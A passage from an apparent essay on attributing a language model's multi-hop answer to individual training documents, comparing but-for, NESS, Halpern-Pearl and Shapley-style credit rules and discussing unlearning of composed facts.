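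*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that seed noise often hides the effect of a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on data about concrete. The predicted and measured effects of removing single examples were almost uncorrelated until the researchers averaged over a very large number of runs, which revealed tiny but real differences. A measured score near 0 can therefore mean that a document was irrelevant, that it had substitutes, or that too few models were trained to detect its effect.

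The result of removing a document can also depend on whether another document replaces it. In the *LoRIF* experiment, the researchers deleted the sequence from its batch of eight, leaving seven, and kept all the later batches the same. Putting another page in its place could have given a different score.

### In defence of the test

Suppose the owner of a₁ asks a developer to delete the page and wants to know whether a retrained model would still output "Leeds". In version II it would, so 0 is the correct score. The leave-one-out score measures what would change if only this document had been missing, and it is correct in all four versions.

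In *Burrage v. United States*, Scalia (2014) defended the test as ordinary English. People will agree that a 1–0 baseball victory resulted from the winning team's one home run, but it would be odd to say that a 5–2 victory resulted from a home run in the first inning. By this standard, it would also be odd to say that the composed fact resulted from a₁.

The sum doesn't have to be 1. The Massachusetts court stressed that a harm can have any number of but-for causes. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for discrimination cases, *Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—"Because of" Defined*, gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each driver's mistake can be a but-for cause, and neither has to be the main one. Courts decide separately how to divide the damages among people who all caused a loss.

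This also answers part of the criticism in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), which rejects leave-one-out as a gold standard because the scores of single examples do not add up to the total reduction in loss. That is true, but the scores need to add up only if someone reads them as each example's share of the reduction.

Edelman goes further and argues that necessity is the only proper meaning of causation. On this view, neither fire caused the loss, and a court that makes the railway pay is applying a separate rule that it should justify openly. Hamblen and Leggatt would call both fires causes. They all agree about what happens if we remove one fire and what happens if we remove both, so for documents, reporting both results matters more than deciding whether to use the word "cause". A score of 0 for a₁ is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the marriage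 pages didn't matter.

That mistake is easy to make with web text. The Massachusetts court could treat cases like the two fires as "exceedingly rare", so courts can use the but-for test for most cases and make an occasional exception. But redundancy is common in training corpora and, as *SCARV* (2026) notes, not an artificial corner case, so cases like the two fires may be the usual ones for training documents.

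### Removing groups

Removing several pages together partly solves the problem. A well-known American textbook on tort law proposed a rule like this for people, under which each person is a cause of an event if their combined conduct is a but-for cause of it but no individual's conduct is.

In version II, removing both marriage pages gives a score of 1, as does removing both birthplace pages. In version III, removing all nine birthplace pages together gives a score of 1. Removing pages in groups solves the redundancy problem, but the overcounting returns because the scores for the two hops in each version now sum to 2. Putting all the pages into one group brings the total down to 1 but doesn't show which pages mattered.

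Someone also has to choose which documents to remove together. Version II has six possible pairs, and the four that mix a marriage page with a birthplace page all score 0. In version IV, a and b are enough for the answer, but removing both scores 0 because d remains, while removing a and d scores 1. Version III has 1,023 possible groups, and 512 of them score 1 simply because they include the marriage page. Adding the soup recipe to a₁ and a₂ doesn't lower their joint score, so the recipe would count as a cause under the textbook's rule.

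*Burrage* depended on the same kind of choice. A man had died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and no expert could say that he would have lived without the heroin. The government argued that the heroin was part of a mixture that did cause the death. Scalia rejected this and noted that, as of 1984, no judicial opinion had approved the textbook's rule. Edelman points out that the answer changes if the test is applied to the use of any prohibited drug instead of the use of heroin. The insurance case raises the same problem with geography. Removing the Covid-19 cases from one 25-mile circle would probably have changed nothing, but about 20 such circles cover most of England.

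We could group training documents by website, author, similar wording or hop. Grouping by website might put a₁ with b₁ and miss the effect. Grouping by hop works best in versions I to III, but we must already know that the model got from Ana Reyes to Leeds through Tom Holt. In version IV, removing every marriage page would not remove the answer, because the model can get it from page d.

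## Which documents are causes when no single one is needed?

Under the but-for test, version II has no causes, because every page has a substitute. Philosophers and lawyers who find this unacceptable have mostly still required a cause to be necessary, but only as part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. The model can answer "Leeds" without a₁, but a₁ is a cause under this revised test because a₁ and b₁ together are enough for the answer and b₁ alone is not.

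### Part of a set that is enough

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace this idea to Arthur Schopenhauer and John Stuart Mill, who held that the cause of an event is a whole set of conditions, each necessary for the set to be sufficient. The philosopher John Mackie gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, when he called a member of such a set an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, a short circuit that burns down a house is insufficient because the fire also needs something to burn. It is a non-redundant part of a sufficient set of conditions, and that set is unnecessary because an arsonist could also have burned the house down.

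Page a₁ fits this description in version II. It can't produce the answer alone, but it is a necessary part of the pair a₁ and b₁, which can. The pair itself is unnecessary because a₂ and b₂ would also produce the answer. Versions I and IV fit less well, because in version I the pair is necessary as well as sufficient, and in version IV page d is sufficient by itself. We can avoid both problems by counting the background too, since somebody could have written a page like d in version I, and a model that hasn't learned English would learn nothing from page d. Even so, Mackie would not have called a₁ a cause. As Wright and Puppe point out, he used INUS conditions to describe general causal laws and went back to the but-for test for particular events.

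The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, also applied the idea to particular events. Under his NESS test, X is a cause of Y if X is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for Y. Fumerton and Kress (2001) note in *Causation and the Law* that Wright, unlike Mackie, allows the sufficient set to be necessary too. Every page in all four versions therefore passes the test. The soup recipe fails because any sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it. The NESS test thus improves on the textbook rule about joint removal, which counted the recipe as a cause.

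If five people each put a drop of poison in a cup of coffee and three drops are enough to kill, Wright would also count each person as a cause, because each drop belongs to a deadly set of three. Similarly, if any nine of ten passing mentions are enough for a model to learn Tom's birthplace, each mention is a cause even though its leave-one-out score is 0.

Fumerton and Kress show that a careless version of the test counts almost anything as a cause. Let N be a set of conditions sufficient for a house fire, and let B be the fact that someone is wearing a blue shirt. The condition "either B is false or N holds" doesn't guarantee a fire by itself, but it does once we add B. The shirt is then a necessary element of a sufficient set. They prevent this by restricting what the set may contain. The problem can't arise with documents as long as the elements are whole pages, because no page amounts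 to "either the soup recipe is missing or a and b are both present".

Their complaint that the test presupposes a deterministic world is harder to avoid, because training has random elements. Suppose each page in version II teaches its hop with probability 0.9. One page per hop then gives the answer 81% of the time, three pages 89%, and all four 98%. If "sufficient" means at least 80%, one page per hop is enough. A threshold of 85% requires three pages, and 95% requires all four, in which case each page passes even the but-for test. Anyone who applies the NESS test to a real model has to choose this threshold and ought to report it.

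### Support sets and removal sets

A support set is a set of pages that is enough for the answer but stops being enough if we drop any page. A removal set is a set of pages whose removal loses the answer, but only if we remove all of them.

| Version | Support sets | Removal sets |
|---|---|---|
| I | {a, b} | {a}; {b} |
| II | {a₁, b₁}; {a₁, b₂}; {a₂, b₁}; {a₂, b₂} | {a₁, a₂}; {b₁, b₂} |
| III | {a, b₁}; {a, b₂}; and so on to {a, b₉} | {a}; {b₁, …, b₉} |
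| IV | {a, b}; {d} | {a, d}; {b, d} |

We can work out either column from the other. To lose the answer, we have to remove at least one page from every support set. In version IV, this means removing d and either a or b. Conversely, a collection of pages is enough only if it includes at least one page from every removal set, since otherwise a whole removal set is missing. Page d belongs to both removal sets in version IV, so it is enough alone. Without d, we need both a and b, because each belongs to only one of the removal sets.

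Every page in a support set is therefore also in some removal set. For example, a₁ is in the support set {a₁, b₁}. If we delete every page outside that set, the model still answers "Leeds", but if we delete a₁ too, it no longer does. So a₁ and some of the other deleted pages, here a₂, form a removal set.

A fact can have far more support sets than removal sets, or the reverse. A fact with three hops and ten pages for each hop has 1,000 support sets but only three removal sets. A fact with three separate routes of two pages each has three support sets and eight removal sets, because each removal set contains one of the two pages from every route.

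All this assumes that adding a page never makes the model stop answering correctly. If the corpus also contained a page that wrongly said Tom Holt was born in York, adding that page could do so, and neither list would fully describe the model.

### The same formula in a database

Suppose a database has a table of marriages and a table of birthplaces, with two rows for Ana's marriage and two for Tom's birthplace. To find where Ana's spouse was born, the database joins the tables by matching the spouse in one with the person in the other. Database researchers call the record of which rows produced an answer its provenance. They can write it as a formula in which multiplication means "used together" and addition means "either will do":

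(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

Each formula, when expanded, has one term for each support set. Version III becomes a(b₁ + … + b₉) and version IV becomes d + ab. If we read the formulas as logic, where 1 + 1 = 1, they give the same values as v(S). In ordinary arithmetic, setting every letter to 1 gives the number of ways to derive the answer, which is one, four, nine and two for versions I to IV respectively.

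*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010) defines causes for the answers a database gives and for those it fails to give, and relates both to provenance. A language model's failure to answer can also have a cause. If the corpus in version I lacked page b, the missing page would explain why the model couldn't name the city.

A database always carries out the join and can record which rows it used, but a language model keeps no such record and often fails to join facts it has learned. For a model, (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) is a hypothesis that researchers can test by retraining on subsets of the training data, as Heidari and colleagues did.

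### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published another definition in 2001, revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in 2015. All three versions describe a situation with variables and structural equations, which fix the value of each variable from the values of others. For Ana Reyes, we can use one variable for each page and one for the answer, with the formula for v as the equation. As Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets them out, the conditions for X to be a cause of an outcome are:

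1. X and the outcome both actually happened.
2. Changing X would change the outcome, perhaps with some other variables held at particular values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The 2001 definition allows variables to be held fixed at values they didn't actually have. In version II we can therefore suppose that a₂ is absent, and then removing a₁ loses the answer. The definition also requires that the answer return when we put a₁ back with a₂ still absent, and it does. By this reasoning every page in all four versions is a cause, as under the NESS test.

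The 2005 revision dealt with a case that has the same formula as version IV. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. In fact A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading is a cause of death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. Similarly, if a corpus contained a and d but not b, the marriage page (a) would count as a cause of "Leeds" although the model had never read where Tom Holt was born. Under the 2005 definition it doesn't count, because the answer must also survive when we make only some of the supposed changes, and it is lost if we remove d without adding b.

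Halpern's 2015 definition is stricter because it lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so we can no longer suppose that a₂ is absent. Removing a₁ alone doesn't change the answer, so the cause is the pair a₁ and a₂. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". If the only variables are the pages and the answer, the causes under this definition are exactly the removal sets in the table.

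This is an advantage over the NESS test, which gives the same result for every page in versions I and II. Under the 2015 definition, a and b are two separate causes in version I, while version II has two joint causes with two members each. Halpern makes the same point with a forest fire, where a dropped match and lightning are separate causes if the fire needed both and a joint cause if either was enough. The definitions still largely agree about which pages have any causal role. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a NESS-based definition is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl one.

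Whether a document counts as a cause also depends on which variables we include. Suppose we add variables that record whether the model learned of the marriage from a₁ only, from a₂ only or from both. If we hold "from a₂ only" at its actual value of 0 and remove a₁, the model can no longer answer, so a₁ becomes a cause in its own right. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who includes such variables must care how the outcome came about. Someone who only wants to know whether the model can answer the question has no reason to include them. Halpern also admits to knowing no convincing argument that any definition of cause is the right one, and thinks we can at most show that a definition is useful.

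### Degree of responsibility

Calling all ten pages in version III causes hides an obvious difference between the marriage page and the rest. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure such differences with

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause in question. Something that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six has a responsibility of 1.

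For documents, the relevant changes are removals. In version I, k is 0 and each page has responsibility 1. In version II, removing a₂ makes a₁ decisive, so k is 1 and each page has responsibility 1/2. In version III, the marriage page has responsibility 1 and each birthplace page has 1/9, because a birthplace page becomes decisive only after the other eight are removed. In version IV, all three pages have responsibility 1/2. A page's responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest removal set that contains it.

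This measure changes less abruptly than the leave-one-out score. When a tenth mention of Tom's birthplace joins nine that were all needed, each mention's responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2, while its leave-one-out score falls to 0. In an example that Hamblen and Leggatt consider, 20 people push a bus over a cliff. Each person's responsibility is 1/8 if 13 people would have been enough and 1/7 if 14 were needed.

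In versions I to III the numbers add up to 2, 1 for each hop, and in version IV they add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of a single credit. They also don't show whether a page gives the answer alone. Page d does, and page a is useless without b, but both get 1/2 because responsibility depends only on how many pages we would have to remove, which is the same for both.

Outsiders rarely know what is in a training corpus. For uncertainty like this, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knows or ought to know. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. We can average over possible corpora in the same way. If there is an even chance that page d exists, versions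 I and IV are equally likely, and the expected responsibility of page a is (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75.

Chockler and Halpern defined responsibility for single causes, and *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) notes that the definition extends easily to joint ones. Responsibility can be hard to calculate. For database queries, the 2010 paper on answers and non-answers proves that finding the causes always takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the database. Calculating responsibility has no such general guarantee, even for queries that use each table only once. It is easy in the running example because we know the formula and each page supplies only one hop.

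### Which route did the model take?

Suppose a model trained on version IV recalls "Leeds" from page d instead of working it out from a and b. Most people would then say that d caused the answer and that a and b had nothing to do with it. But v(S) is the same whichever route the model takes, so everything calculated from v, including the support sets and responsibilities, is the same too.

Philosophers call this preemption. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) describes an easy case, in which a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot fails the but-for test because the victim would have died anyway, but it passes the NESS test because it was sufficient for the death. The supervisor's shot isn't a rival cause because it never happened.

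Version IV is harder because the model actually trained on all three pages. It is closer to Halpern's example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If we record only who threw, the two are interchangeable. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Billy's rock didn't hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle doesn't break without Suzy's throw, so Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's isn't. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0.

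We can do the same for the model by adding one variable for whether recall produced the answer and another for whether composition did. If composition did not, and we hold that fixed, removing page d would stop the model from giving the answer, so d is a cause and a and b are not parts of any cause.

Fumerton and Kress argue that the NESS test can't give this result in every case of preemption. Their objection concerns the word "sufficient". If a set of conditions is sufficient whenever its presence and the laws of nature guarantee the outcome, then Billy's accurate throw seems to qualify, because it guarantees that the bottle breaks, whether or not his rock is the one that breaks it. Pages a and b would likewise guarantee "Leeds" even if the model never combined them. Guaranteeing a fact can't be the same as causing it, because the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun guarantee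 that the pole is ten feet high without causing it to be that height.

Wright replies, as he and Puppe present it, that the preempted condition belonged to a set that was never complete. If one fire destroys a house before another arrives, the second fire's set lacks an intact house, just as the set containing Billy's rock lacks an intact bottle. Fumerton and Kress anticipate this kind of reply and think it risks circularity. If a set is sufficient only when the causal process ran to completion, we need to know what a causal process is before we can use the test to find causes.

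The test may well be circular as a definition of causation, but that matters less for finding out what a model did. From Wright's reply, we at least know to look for the step that the idle route failed to complete. We can check whether a house was still standing, but to find the incomplete step in a language model we have to look inside it. A model can also run both routes at once, a case the two rocks don't illustrate. If each route raises the probability of "Leeds", then a, b and d all contributed.

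Retraining can provide a hint if we replace pages instead of removing them. Suppose we change page b to say that Tom Holt was born in Bradford, leave d unchanged and train again. An answer of "Bradford" would suggest that the model uses composition when the two routes disagree, and "Leeds" would suggest that it uses recall. But the original corpus didn't contain this disagreement, and like all retraining, the test gives evidence only about the new model.

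*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct tool, the Jacobian lens, to read out entities that a model represents in its middle layers but doesn't mention in its reply. Finding "Tom Holt" there while the model answers the question about Ana's spouse would be weak evidence of composition, because the model might represent him merely through association with Ana. Wang and colleagues were looking for related facts rather than testing which route an answer took, and they accepted an entity only after the model had also stated how it was connected. A stronger test would swap Tom Holt for another man in the model's internal representation, as with written steps. If the answer is still "Leeds", the model more likely recalled it than composed it, although it may also represent Tom Holt somewhere the experimenter missed.

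### Making a model forget a composed fact

The choice of route matters less to someone who wants the fact removed. Suppose Ana Reyes asks a developer to delete the statement that her spouse was born in Leeds. If the developer deletes only page d, the model can still derive the city from a and b, and so can a person who asks it two separate questions. The developer therefore also has to delete either a or b, as the removal sets in version IV show. If several pages state the marriage and several state the birthplace, the developer has to delete all the pages for one or the other. In version III, that means the one marriage page or all nine birthplace pages.

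Retraining a large model after each request costs too much, so researchers study unlearning, which changes a finished model to remove particular facts. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, introduced the stricter goal of deep unlearning, in which nobody can deduce the target fact from the facts the model keeps. Their "minimal deep unlearning set" is a removal set made up of facts instead of pages. For example, if Xavier Ross is Camila Flores's husband and Wyatt Ross's father, the paper's rules imply that Wyatt is Camila's child, so making the model forget that Wyatt is her child requires making it forget one of the other two facts.

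Wu and colleagues trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They then tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. Recall measured how much of a minimal set the model had forgotten, and accuracy measured how many other facts it had kept. None of the four unlearning methods averaged at least 0.8 on both. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the target less likely, had one of the best results, with a recall of 0.75 on Llama 2 7B when accuracy was at least 0.8. It could remove the target statement alone without much damage, so the difficulty came from the supporting facts. Deeply unlearning a single relationship could require removing more than ten others.

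In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested real facts. They gave a second language model, the judge, the related facts that an unlearned model still held, and had it rate how confidently it could infer the target fact. In most settings, they measured at least 20% less forgetting this way than when they tested the target statement alone. Some of these inferences are looser than Ana's. After a model had unlearned that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, the judge inferred it from the firm's association with a company that owns the building, which makes the statement plausible but doesn't prove it.

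A model's answers to multi-hop questions can also reveal knowledge that survives unlearning. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) tried to make Llama 3 8B forget facts using a standard method that lowers the probability of the old answer. The forgetting score was 0.635 on direct questions but only 0.406 on multi-hop ones. Their own method scored 1.000 on both. But it deliberately preserves neighbouring facts, so a person might still be able to ask for those separately and combine them.

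To choose which supporting facts to remove, Wang and colleagues searched each model for chains of facts that imply the target. They then calculated a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain they had found. Each fact's weight was the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to keep the facts in which the model is most confident. For Ana and Tom in version III, it would probably remove the marriage, since the model learned the birthplace from nine pages.

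They tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books for each of two models, using five unlearning methods. The table gives the results for one method, which also trains the model on facts it should keep. A forgetting score of 1 means every chain tested was broken. The other columns give the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers kept | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers kept |
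|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

The cut's most favourable result on Qwen was to achieve most of the forgetting with much less damage to nearby answers. With the other four methods, removing the target alone scored about 0.8, presumably because the training also damaged supporting facts. Adding the cut raised the score to 0.905–0.936, but the share of nearby answers kept fell from 85–89% to 75–78%. Forgetting also became harder with more targets. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen, the score with the cut fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

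Gemma's lower scores may partly reflect chains that the search missed. The search kept 1,376 chains for Gemma, while a reference graph built from the books contained 2,794 that the model should have been able to use. For Qwen, the figures were 2,618 and 3,197. A cut breaks only the chains that the search has found. If the model has also learned that Tom Holt is the father of Ana's children, it can lose the fact about the marriage and still make a good guess at "Leeds".

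## How can credit be divided among joint causes?

A developer removing a fact needs to know which pages to delete, while someone paying for the fact needs a number for each page. Those numbers have to add up to the money available. Leave-one-out scores and degrees of responsibility don't guarantee that total. In version II, the scores add up to 0 and the responsibilities to 2.

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide what a group achieves together. Here, each page is a player, and v(S) is what the players in S achieve without the rest. The best-known rule for dividing credit is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If pages are added one at a time, the page whose addition makes the model answer correctly gets all the credit. A page's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

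The three pages in Version IV can be arranged in six orders. Page d gets the credit in the four orders where it comes first or second. Page a gets it only in the order b, a, d, and page b only in the order a, b, d. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for d and 1/6 each for a and b.

The Banzhaf value, a common measure of voting power, does not depend on the order in which pages are added. A page's value is the fraction of subsets of the other pages for which adding that page turns a wrong answer into a right one. For page d, the subsets are nothing, a alone, b alone, and both. Adding d helps in the first three, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. Adding a helps only when b is present and d is absent, which is one of four subsets, so its value is 1/4.

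Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, argue that the but-for test lacks this. The test measures only what someone adds to the full group, but a person who adds nothing to the full group may still add something to a smaller one.

### One curve for three rules

Suppose that every other page is present with probability p, independently of the rest. A page's expected added value then depends on p, and we can draw it as a curve. In version I, page a adds 1 if b is present and 0 otherwise, so its curve is simply p. In version II, a₁ adds something only if a₂ is absent and at least one birthplace page is present. The probability of this is

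(1 − p)(2p − p²) = 2p − 3p² + p³.

At p = 1 all the other pages are present, so the height of the curve is the leave-one-out score, here 0. At p = 1/2 every subset of the other pages is equally likely, so the height is the Banzhaf value, here 1 − 3/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The Shapley value is the average height of the curve between 0 and 1:

∫₀¹ (2p − 3p² + p³) dp = 1 − 1 + 1/4 = 1/4.

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) credits this result to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who published it in 1972. We can see why it holds by giving each page a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders of arrival equally likely. When a page arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p.

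| Version | Page | Curve | Leave-one-out (p = 1) | Banzhaf (p = 1/2) | Shapley (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a or b | p | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| II | any page | 2p − 3p² + p³ | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| III | a | 1 − (1 − p)⁹ | 1 | 511/512 | 9/10 |
| III | each of b₁ to b₉ | p(1 − p)⁸ | 0 | 1/512 | 1/90 |
| IV | d | 1 − p² | 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| IV | a or b | p(1 − p) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The Shapley values add up to 1 in every version. The Banzhaf values add up to 1 in version I, 1.5 in version II, slightly more than 1 in version III and 1.25 in version IV.

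The curve can also be used to calculate leave-one-out scores for unreliable pages. If each page in version II teaches its hop with probability p, its score is p times the height of its curve at p, which is why those scores were small when p was 0.9 and larger when p was 0.5.

Many other rules weight parts of the curve differently. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, describe a family in which equal weight everywhere gives the Shapley value and all the weight at one point gives a version of the Banzhaf value. They cite earlier experiments in which the best choice varied by task. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) includes leave-one-out in the same family, with all its weight on the largest subset.

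In our four versions, changing p can produce ties between pages for the same question but never reverses their ranking. It can reverse comparisons between pages for different questions. When p is below about 0.38, a₁ in version II adds more than a in version I, because a₁ can combine with either of two birthplace pages and a has only one possible partner. Above that point, a adds more because it has no substitute.

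### Why the scarce page gets 90%

Both hops in version III are necessary, but the Shapley value gives the marriage page 9/10 of the credit and the nine birthplace pages 1/10 in total. Each page's share is the probability that it completes the answer when the ten pages are added in random order. The marriage page comes first in only a tenth of the orders. In every other order, at least one birthplace page comes before it, so the marriage page completes the answer. When the marriage page comes first, the next page completes the answer, and it is equally likely to be any of the nine birthplace pages, so each gets 1/10 × 1/9 = 1/90.

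For a two-hop fact with m pages for one hop and n for the other, each of the m pages gets

n / (m(m + n)),

which makes n / (m + n) for the whole hop. If Tom Holt became more famous and 99 pages gave his birthplace, the marriage page would get 99% of the credit. The model's reasoning would be the same as before. A Shapley value therefore partly measures how hard a page is to replace. That is reasonable if we are deciding which page to protect from deletion, but odd if we want to know how much of the answer came from the marriage and how much from the birthplace.

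Ferey and Dehez use a smaller case of the same kind. Three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where 75 units are enough to kill the fish. One firm pours 50 units and the other two pour 30 each, so the fish die only if the largest polluter and at least one other firm contribute. The largest polluter's Shapley share of the damages is 2/3, and the others owe 1/6 each. Under the but-for test, the largest polluter would pay everything, which Ferey and Dehez consider unfair.

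These are the same shares as in version IV, where the largest polluter is necessary but can't kill the fish alone. Page d, by contrast, can produce the answer alone but isn't necessary. Similarly, two pages get 1/2 each whether the model needs both, as in version I, or either one would be enough. The Banzhaf value doesn't distinguish these cases either. We therefore can't tell from a page's share alone whether the model needed the other pages too or could have used them instead.

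### Dividing by hop first

We can avoid the 90% by dividing the credit first between the hops and then within each hop. The Owen value, another of Guillermo Owen's ideas, does this. Liu and colleagues warn against confusing it with his curve, because it applies only when someone has already sorted the players into groups. Pages still arrive in random order, but all the pages in a group arrive together. In version III, the marriage page is therefore equally likely to come before or after all nine birthplace pages. It gets 1/2 of the credit, and each birthplace page gets 1/18.

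For versions I and II, grouping by hop gives the same result as the Shapley value. Version IV is harder to group because page d supplies the answer rather than a hop. If we group by route, with d in one group and a and b in the other, d gets 1/2 and a and b get 1/4 each. If we put each page in its own group, we get the Shapley values again, with 2/3 for d and 1/6 each for a and b.

Hop-based grouping addresses the objection to version III, but it requires us to know the hops, as joint removal does. Grouping can also give identical pages different amounts of credit. Suppose three pages all state the final answer and two of them are on the same website. If we group by website, those two get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2, even though any of the three would have worked equally well.

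### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, start from the NESS test and reach a related rule. In their view, a person either is or isn't a necessary element of a particular sufficient set, but one person can be a necessary element of more sets than another, and we can count those sets. They consider two ways of counting, and in each they divide a person's count by the total for everyone so that the shares add up to 1.

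The narrower count includes only support sets. For our versions I to III, it gives the same shares as dividing by hop first. In version III, for example, nine support sets of two pages each make 18 memberships. The marriage page has nine of them and each birthplace page has one, so the marriage page's share is 1/2 and each birthplace page's share is 1/18.

Braham and van Hees reject this count because it can give someone who could have acted alone a smaller share than those who could not. In their example, a proposal passes if member 1 of a committee supports it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote for it. Member 1 belongs to one support set, which contains nobody else, while each of the others belongs to three. The shares are 1/13 for member 1 and 3/13 for each of the others, which seems backwards.

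Their preferred count also includes sets that contain members they don't need, as long as the set would no longer be enough without the member whose share is being calculated. Member 1 is then necessary in 11 sets and each of the others in three, so member 1's share is 11/23 and each of the others gets 3/23. This is the same as dividing each member's Banzhaf value by the total of those values.

Another of their examples has the same structure as version IV. One toxin is enough to kill the fish in a river, and two others can do it only together. The narrower count gives each toxin 1/3 of the credit. The wider count gives 3/5 to the toxin that works alone and 1/5 to each of the others, which seems a better description of page d as well. But in version III, the wider count gives the marriage page more than 98%, an even worse imbalance than under the Shapley value. The objection about acting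 alone doesn't apply there, because no page in version III is enough by itself. I therefore think the committee example is a good reason to reject the narrower count for version IV, but not for version III.

### The axioms and the people who reject them

Shapley proved that his is the only rule that meets four conditions, which game theorists call axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole outcome. More exactly, they add up to v(all documents) minus v(none), in case the model can sometimes guess the answer.
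- Symmetry: two pages that add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- Null player: a page that never adds anything, such as the soup recipe, gets nothing.
- Additivity: a page's credit for two outcomes together equals its credit for one plus its credit for the other.

Computing the shares would in principle require retraining the model on every subset of the corpus, but the null-player condition greatly reduces this work. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that we can leave out documents that have no effect on the prediction without changing any document's share. If the documents we leave out have small effects, the error in a page's share is at most half of their combined effect on what that page adds. The bound is half because, in a random order, an omitted document comes before the page only half the time.

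Machine-learning researchers mostly object to efficiency. *Beta Shapley* (2021) argues that the total doesn't matter for finding low-quality training examples, because doubling every value leaves the ranking unchanged. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) makes the same point about detecting bad data. But without efficiency, the remaining conditions allow many rules, and someone has to choose one. The argument also holds only if a ranking is all you need. In version II, paying each page its Banzhaf value in pounds would cost £1.50 for an answer that earned £1.

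Braham and van Hees object to additivity. They argue that combining two situations creates a new causal structure, so a person's causal share in the combination need not be the sum of the separate shares. Ferey and Dehez defend additivity with a case about two polluted fish farms. A and B are equally responsible for the loss at one farm, and B and C for the loss at the other. An additive rule makes each of them pay the same amount whether the court settles the two losses together or separately.

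The dispute matters once a model answers more than one question. Suppose page b in version IV also gives Tom Holt's year of birth, and a second question asks when Ana Reyes's spouse was born. The answer can be worked out from pages a and b together, and d adds nothing. If each answer earns £1 and we divide the money by Banzhaf values scaled to add up to the payment, d gets £0.60 for the first question and nothing for the second. If we add up the Banzhaf values for both questions before scaling, each page has a total of 3/4, so d gets a third of £2, or about £0.67. The Shapley value gives d about £0.67 either way. I think this is a good argument for additivity in routine payments, where someone could otherwise gain by choosing how to bundle the questions. It isn't an argument against Braham and van Hees, who were measuring causal contribution to a single event, not designing a payment system.

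### Who counts as a party

In version I, a and b get 1/2 each. But the answer also depends on t, the text from which the model learned to combine facts. If we count t as a third party, all three get 1/3, and both page owners lose a third of their money even though the model hasn't changed.

The result changes again if the text consists of separate documents. Suppose there are nine worked examples. If any one of them is enough to teach the model to combine facts, a and b get about 49% of the credit each and the nine examples share less than 2%. If the model needs all nine, each of the eleven documents is necessary and gets 1/11, so the examples together get 82%. We can't say whether the people who wrote the examples deserve almost nothing or most of the money without knowing how many examples the model needed.

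Ownership raises the same problem. Braham and van Hees describe three firms that each dump a toxin into a river, where any one toxin is enough to kill the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. If one firm buys another and continues to dump both toxins, the merged firm's share is 1/2 when counting firms and 2/3 when counting acts of dumping. Braham and van Hees favour counting acts because the sale did not change what went into the river.

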